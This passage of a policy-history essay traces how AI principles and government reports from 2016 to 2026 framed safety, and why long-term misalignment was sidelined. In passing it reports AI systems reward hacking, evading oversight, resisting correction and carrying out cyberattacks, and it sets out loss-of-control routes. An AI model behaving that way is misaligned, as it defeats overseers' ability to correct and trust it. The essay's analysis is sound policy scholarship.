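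The principle does not mention loss of control, so a reader who had not seen the report might picture only an emergency button on a factory robot. The wording is still fairly demanding, because a developer could not "ensure" that people could override a very capable system without solving something like the off-switch problem of Soares and colleagues. But the phrase "as appropriate" allows a developer to argue that a particular system does not need the mechanism.

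The revision also moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4, on safety, to the principle on accountability, because they apply to all the principles. Principle 1.4 gained a clause on protecting the integrity of information, in response to worries about fake content from generative AI, so it came to cover false news stories as well as systems that people need to shut down.

By 2023, the OECD had changed its approach to general AI. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* from that year describes a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for possible general AI and reduce its risks well in advance, despite disagreement over how likely it is and when it might arrive. The White House had faced similar uncertainty in 2016 but concluded that concerns about general AI should have little impact on policy.

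### How often safety appeared on the lists

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents from governments, companies and other organizations through web searches, links and citations, and sorted their principles into 11 groups by hand. Safety was grouped with security and the prevention of harm under "non-maleficence", a group that appeared in 60 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68. Trust was a separate group and appeared in only 28, so it was not yet the usual heading for the other principles.

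*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. The safety and security theme appeared in 81 percent of the documents, and fairness in all of them. The paper found that "safety" usually meant that a system worked properly and avoided unintended harm, while "security" was about outside threats. Amodei and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between accidents and attacks.

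Neither survey had a main category for long-term misalignment. Fjeld and colleagues came closest with "consideration of long term effects", a principle they placed under professional responsibility. But it covered any distant effect, so a general discussion of society's future could qualify. Their theme on human control, which appeared in 69 percent of the documents, was largely about people's ability to opt out of automated decisions or have a human review them.

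Despite the missing category, the sample of Fjeld and colleagues included the Asilomar and Beijing principles, which both discuss superintelligence. A concern that only a few documents raise becomes hard to see once researchers group principles by what most documents have in common. A passing mention of safety also counts the same as a detailed chapter, so the counts are better evidence that officials and companies recognized the word than that they gave it much weight.

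### The word in later frameworks

By 2024, according to the OECD's report, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others had drawn on its principles for their own. Several of the main standards and frameworks in use in 2026 put safety on a similar list or connect it with trust:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" as a separate item.
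- Britain's 2023 principles for regulators put "safety, security and robustness" first of five.
- The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI uses much of the OECD's wording, including its phrases about the entire lifecycle and unreasonable risks.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of December 2023 for how organizations manage AI, includes safety among the objectives they might set.
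- The EU's AI Act gives promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI as one of its purposes and uses a definition of AI based on the OECD's.
- The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI adopts the OECD's definition too, and asks governments to promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs.

### Did the list help safety?

Ángel Gurría, the OECD's secretary-general in 2019, predicted that the principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". The OECD compared them to its privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding but became the basis for many privacy laws. The later frameworks suggest that Gurría was largely right. The OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024, but that total is less useful as evidence about safety because it includes projects such as a French program to help small businesses adopt AI.

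The 2024 revision is probably the best evidence for Gurría's side. When governments became worried about loss of control, they could add a clause to a safety principle that dozens of countries had already accepted instead of negotiating a new agreement.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the European expert group, called the term "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 op-ed, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. He described it as a marketing story for tomorrow's customers. Joanna Bryson had argued in a 2018 essay, *No One Should Trust AI*, that people should hold companies accountable for their software instead of trusting the software.

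The objection about language is the weaker one. People call a rope trustworthy without thinking it has a character, and computer engineers had used the word for decades. Metzinger's point about marketing has more support in the official texts. The OECD's recommendation refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", and the American order and standards plan both treated trust as a way to get more people to use AI.

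Customers can judge some kinds of safety well enough. For example, a mushroom identification app that makes people sick will get terrible reviews. Customers are worse at judging failures that are very rare or that mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Long-term misalignment is even harder for them to judge, because a system that hid it would earn an excellent reputation.

A list also makes it tempting to let strength in one quality make up for weakness in another. Suppose a buyer scores two systems from 0 to 10 on each of NIST's seven characteristics and compares the averages. The first system gets 2 for safety and 9 for everything else, for an average of 8. The second gets 7 for everything. The buyer chooses the first, although it is much less safe.

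Neither the OECD nor NIST recommends doing this. The OECD wants people to consider its principles "as a whole". In its 2023 framework, NIST expects developers to balance the characteristics, but it gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. A buyer could also set a minimum score for safety before comparing anything else. The OECD's "unreasonable" risk might serve as that minimum, but each government would have to decide which risks are unreasonable. When the OECD asked adherents about their experience, most of those that had struggled said they had trouble turning the principles into practical measures.

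## Why long-term misalignment was left out: the rival explanations

Apart from Thomas Metzinger, few of the people who drafted these documents have explained in public why long-term misalignment got so little space. Most of the reasons have to be inferred from the texts and from what officials said later. Five explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once, but they predict somewhat different documents:

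| Explanation | What the documents should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Officials followed expert opinion | Accurate accounts of experts' forecasts, which change when the forecasts do |
| Safety researchers offered near-term vocabulary | The researchers' own examples, with gaps only where the researchers left them |
| Accidents fitted existing regulators | Firm recommendations where an agency already has powers, vague ones elsewhere |
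| Governments wanted growth and feared falling behind | Safety as a way to get people to use AI, and little that would slow its development |
| Science fiction tainted the topic | No mention of superintelligence and no reason for the omission, or a mention alongside films |

### What the experts thought in 2016

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from a survey that overlapped with the White House workshops. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Their average forecast was a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 10 percent chance of this happening within nine years.

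The White House's phrase "at least decades away" was therefore a fair summary of the middle forecast. But its claim that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years did not fit the survey, in which researchers put the chance at one in ten within nine years. The survey came out in 2017, too late for the White House to read, but it measured what researchers believed while the report was being written.

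The forecasts also varied with the wording of the question and with who answered it. When the survey asked some researchers when machines would take over every occupation, which is logically similar to doing every task, the 50 percent date was 122 years away. Researchers who had gone to university in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. This regional gap fits with the Beijing AI Principles calling for research on superintelligence while the White House deferred the subject. It is weak evidence, though, because many of the researchers educated in Asia worked elsewhere and the State Council's plan barely touched on the danger.

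The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. This does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expected extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), were more pessimistic, giving about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But some of them came from conferences on general AI and the theory of AI, and probably took the subject more seriously than most.

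Grace and colleagues also showed researchers an argument by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 research agenda, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent called the problem at least moderately important, and only 11 percent said it was not a real problem. Yet 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research more priority, and 12 percent wanted less.

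An official who followed these answers would have written that the problem was real but not urgent, and that it deserved more research money. The White House's deferral comes fairly close to this, but the Lords committee's contrast between superintelligence and AI's "real" risks does not. Neither do the documents that never mention the subject.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence gave officials another expert view in September 2016. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, covered eight areas of life in which AI was starting to affect cities. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the report concentrated on specialized technologies because general intelligence was "much further from realization". That was reasonable for a study that stopped at 2030, but leaving out later decades was a choice of scope,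 not a finding. The reference list in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) names Oren Etzioni among the report's authors. Etzioni had also opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time, so officials who consulted both sources were partly hearing from the same people.

Ed Felten, who had led the White House's work on AI, wrote after leaving office, "Like many computer scientists, I'm a Singularity skeptic." In that post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he argued that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, replied in a comment that the human population had once grown that fast, as its growth rate rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent.

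Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces another of Felten's arguments, that the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for over 30 years even though computing power grew exponentially. On the rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64 percent, and a player with a 1,000-point lead has an expected score of 99.7 percent. A program that gained 50 points a year would therefore go from an even match to almost certain victory in 20 years. Felten's argument counts against a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, but much less against machines that overtake people gradually and resist correction.

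Officials who relied on the experts also inherited their mistakes. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it did so within about ten. But they were too optimistic about robots, expecting them to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022.

### Borrowed words and existing agencies

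The White House report took its five safety problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the second explanation is clearly right about some of the wording. But Olah had introduced the five as "forward thinking, long-term research questions", and the White House applied them to systems about to be used outside the laboratory. The word "accident" could also describe much larger risks. In 2012 Huw Price, who was founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, quoted Tallinn as saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

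Researchers supplied convenient words, but officials chose which ones to use. The White House report left out points that Bostrom and Soares had made in their letters, including the off-switch problem, so its omissions were not all inherited from researchers. American defense officials had also been writing about unintended engagements since 2012, four years before the Google paper.

The third explanation has better support. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), Felten recalled that the government wanted to understand "how AI affects the missions of government". Keeping cars and aircraft safe was already the mission of some agency, but keeping future general AI correctable was not. Likewise, the recommendations on cars and aircraft name the department that should act, while the cleaning robot's problems led only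 to an appeal to professional societies. The federal research plan calls for work on value alignment, which is consistent with this explanation because the plan was written for agencies that fund research, and they can fund work on a problem that nobody regulates.

Existing institutions still shape which risks get attention. In 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, Collins, a former White House adviser, pointed out that extreme risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons fit national security priorities because many officials were already worried about both. Officials had not worried in the same way about systems that resist correction.

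### Growth, and the fear of looking foolish

At the Pittsburgh workshop in June 2016, Andrew Moore warned that accidents could frighten the public and freeze AI research. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely rejected after a public backlash. A government that wanted growth therefore had strong reasons both to prevent accidents and to avoid sounding alarmed. Of the rival explanations, this one best accounts for how much officials cared about small failures.

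The opening letter of the White House report does link AI to economic growth. Hibbard went further and suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's impact when they reported that many people compared it to advances in mobile computing. Felten's later remarks suggest the officials were sincere. Months after leaving the government, when he no longer had to reassure the public, he still ranked AI "up there with the internet and mobile computing".

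Jobs were the economic worry that officials recalled most readily. Obama said in the *Wired* interview, which Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* also covers, that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the singularity. Terah Lyons, who had advised the federal chief technology officer, pressed the next administration on the same subject in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017). Lyons later told EY (2018) that Obama had taken a personal interest in AI, so a lack of attention from the top does not explain the omission.

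Fear of falling behind explains the documents of 2019 better than those of 2016. When the White House report came out in 2016, China had not yet published its national plan, and the report's argument about long-term concerns rests on their being distant and uncertain, not on a race. The American executive order of February 2019 was largely about keeping the lead in AI.

Many anecdotes support the science fiction explanation. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence in Pittsburgh, it amused the audience. *White House* (Mlot, 2016), a PCMag news story, covered the White House report under a headline about not worrying about killer robots and opened with what the movies had taught people. A drafter who expected such coverage had a reason to say little. This may be the best explanation for the Commons report, which quoted Hawking's warning and then dropped the subject without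 giving an argument.

Embarrassment is a poor explanation for other documents. The White House gave its reasons over two pages. The Lords committee put its first eight questions to a panel that included Bostrom, according to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, which would be an odd choice for a committee afraid of the subject. Felten named the warnings of Hawking and Musk as one of three things that led the government to write its 2016 reports, along with industry's interest and technical progress. He described "this idea being in the air". The publicity that made the subject embarrassing also helped put it on the agenda.

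Officials probably thought long-term misalignment could wait mainly because of expert opinion. The structure of existing agencies and the wish for growth better explain why nearly all the practical recommendations dealt with accidents. Those two factors could have shaped the recommendations without anyone being dishonest, and they would have had much the same effect even if the experts had been more worried.

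### Did the framing help?

Defenders of the accident framing can point out that it gave skeptics and worriers common ground, since both wanted to prevent accidents and disagreed only about how large one could be. By 2017 some people who feared superintelligence were proposing to talk about "AI accidents" more often for this reason. They thought an official who raised human extinction in a meeting risked ridicule, but could start with an accident such as a stock market crash and move on to larger ones.

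Others in the same circles objected that "accident" suggests a departure from how a system normally works, while a system with the wrong goal would do harm by working normally. They also expected researchers to relabel ordinary robotics work as AI safety to get funding, since robots often crash into things.

Later events give the defenders some support. Reward hacking, which the 2016 paper illustrated with a robot that covers a mess instead of cleaning it up, is now a standard term for behavior that testers find in the most capable models. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used the framing to warn policymakers that even the most advanced tools could fail unpredictably in power plants, hospitals and weapons. Toner later served on OpenAI's board and told Congress in 2024 that people in policy treated general AI as science fiction or marketing while the companies' engineers pursued it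 in earnest. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the 2025 AI Action Plan, still argues that many measures against catastrophe also make ordinary products more reliable. But nobody can test what blunter language would have done, and research on very capable systems might have grown just as fast once such systems existed.

The critics have two different complaints. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that talk of accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the railroads of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Many historians think this helped to start and widen the war, though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A different agreement between governments might have helped, but better engineers would not have. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists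 to join the engineers, and wanted more work on international norms.

Even people who study catastrophic risk disagree about what "accident" implies. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* treats disasters caused by negligence as neither accident nor misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling a product failure an accident tends to invite blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Both usages are common, which is a drawback in a policy term.

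Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the other complaint in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They thought dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the two subjects are connected. Their criticism applies to the government reports' habit of covering only systems in use or about to be. It applies less to the idea of an accident, which Amodei and colleagues had extended to include superintelligence.

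The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which 30 countries commissioned, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are its version of the accident category, and they include loss of control as well as bias and unreliability. This gave long-term misalignment a place it had lacked in the old scheme. The second report, in February 2026, kept the same three groups.

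But loss of control does not fit neatly there either. A House of Lords Library briefing summarizes several routes to it described in the 2025 report. Someone might deliberately build a system that resists control, which is misuse. Developers might specify a goal badly and get a system that evades oversight, which is an accident. Or competition might push organizations to automate faster than anyone can supervise, until people have given up control to systems that never malfunctioned. This last route is structural risk, which an official looking only for faulty systems would miss. Baroness Kidron made a similar argument in the Lords in January 2026, warning that AI would escape control because people had built arrangements where nobody was responsible or able to intervene.

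### What moved governments after 2022

In November 2023, 28 governments agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park that warns of risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase later reappeared in the EU's AI Act. It keeps the old division into misuse and accidents, but includes alignment under accidents.

Critics now had the opposite worry from critics in 2016. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Britain had centered the summit on "safety", a word often associated with fears of superintelligence, rather than on privacy, labor or democracy. Matt Clifford, who helped organize the summit for the prime minister, told members of parliament that the government also counted bias, misinformation and electoral interference as safety risks, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

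Later surveys by Grace and others suggest that advances in AI capability explain the change. New arguments do not, since Soares and colleagues had published theirs in 2015 and Price had sent the Commons committee the case for permanent monitoring in 2016. In the summer of 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. ChatGPT came out that November, and by the autumn of 2023 the date had moved to 2047, according to the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers still put the median probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, but they expected such machines much sooner, and the argument for waiting had always depended on when they would arrive.

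AI's growing capability also weakened the association between long-term misalignment and science fiction. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Peers were still quoting it in 2026. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser until January 2025, sorted AI's risks and opportunities into security, economic, social and existential ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*.

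Politics better explains the changes in 2025. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's statement, which was mainly about inclusion and sustainability. Lawfare devoted a podcast to whether "security" was replacing "safety" as the main framework. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

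The new names don't reliably show what the institutes work on. When ministers renamed the British institute, they dropped bias from its focus, undoing the link between fairness and safety that the White House had drawn in 2016 and Clifford had defended in 2023, but they kept loss of control. One of the institute's teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, and another funds alignment research. In the United States, the new name did come with a shift in emphasis toward innovation, although a further renaming in 2026 put "Super Intelligence" in the office's title.

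Two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 show how far the British position had moved. The first followed a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought general AI could arrive by 2030, and that the true danger was "failing to think enough" about it. He also told peers that "trust is what turns safety into growth", an argument similar to those in the 2019 documents.

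Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee that found AI's risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence, now wanted binding legislation before superintelligence arrived. One of his reasons was a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025, in which AI agents carried out the attacks. He asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that the government was still deciding at which level to regulate. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill.

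Spending suggests similar priorities. The government had about £500 million for a unit supporting British AI companies, while its alignment project was to distribute up to £15 million. These figures leave out the institute's own budget, but that does not change which goal came first. Canada's government made a similar choice when it picked advisers for its AI strategy. One adviser wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the 30 focused on safety.

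AI's capabilities therefore seem to have persuaded officials that the risk was real, while politics determined what they called it and how little they required of companies. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records the second debate, on a proposed moratorium on superintelligence, in which Clement-Jones reminded peers that eight years earlier his committee had recommended an approach like Warnock's and nobody had followed it. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. She declined to speculate about legislation, but said the institute was tracking the capabilities that could help AI evade human control. The White House had also deferred action in 2016, but it had no permanent body to monitor AI.
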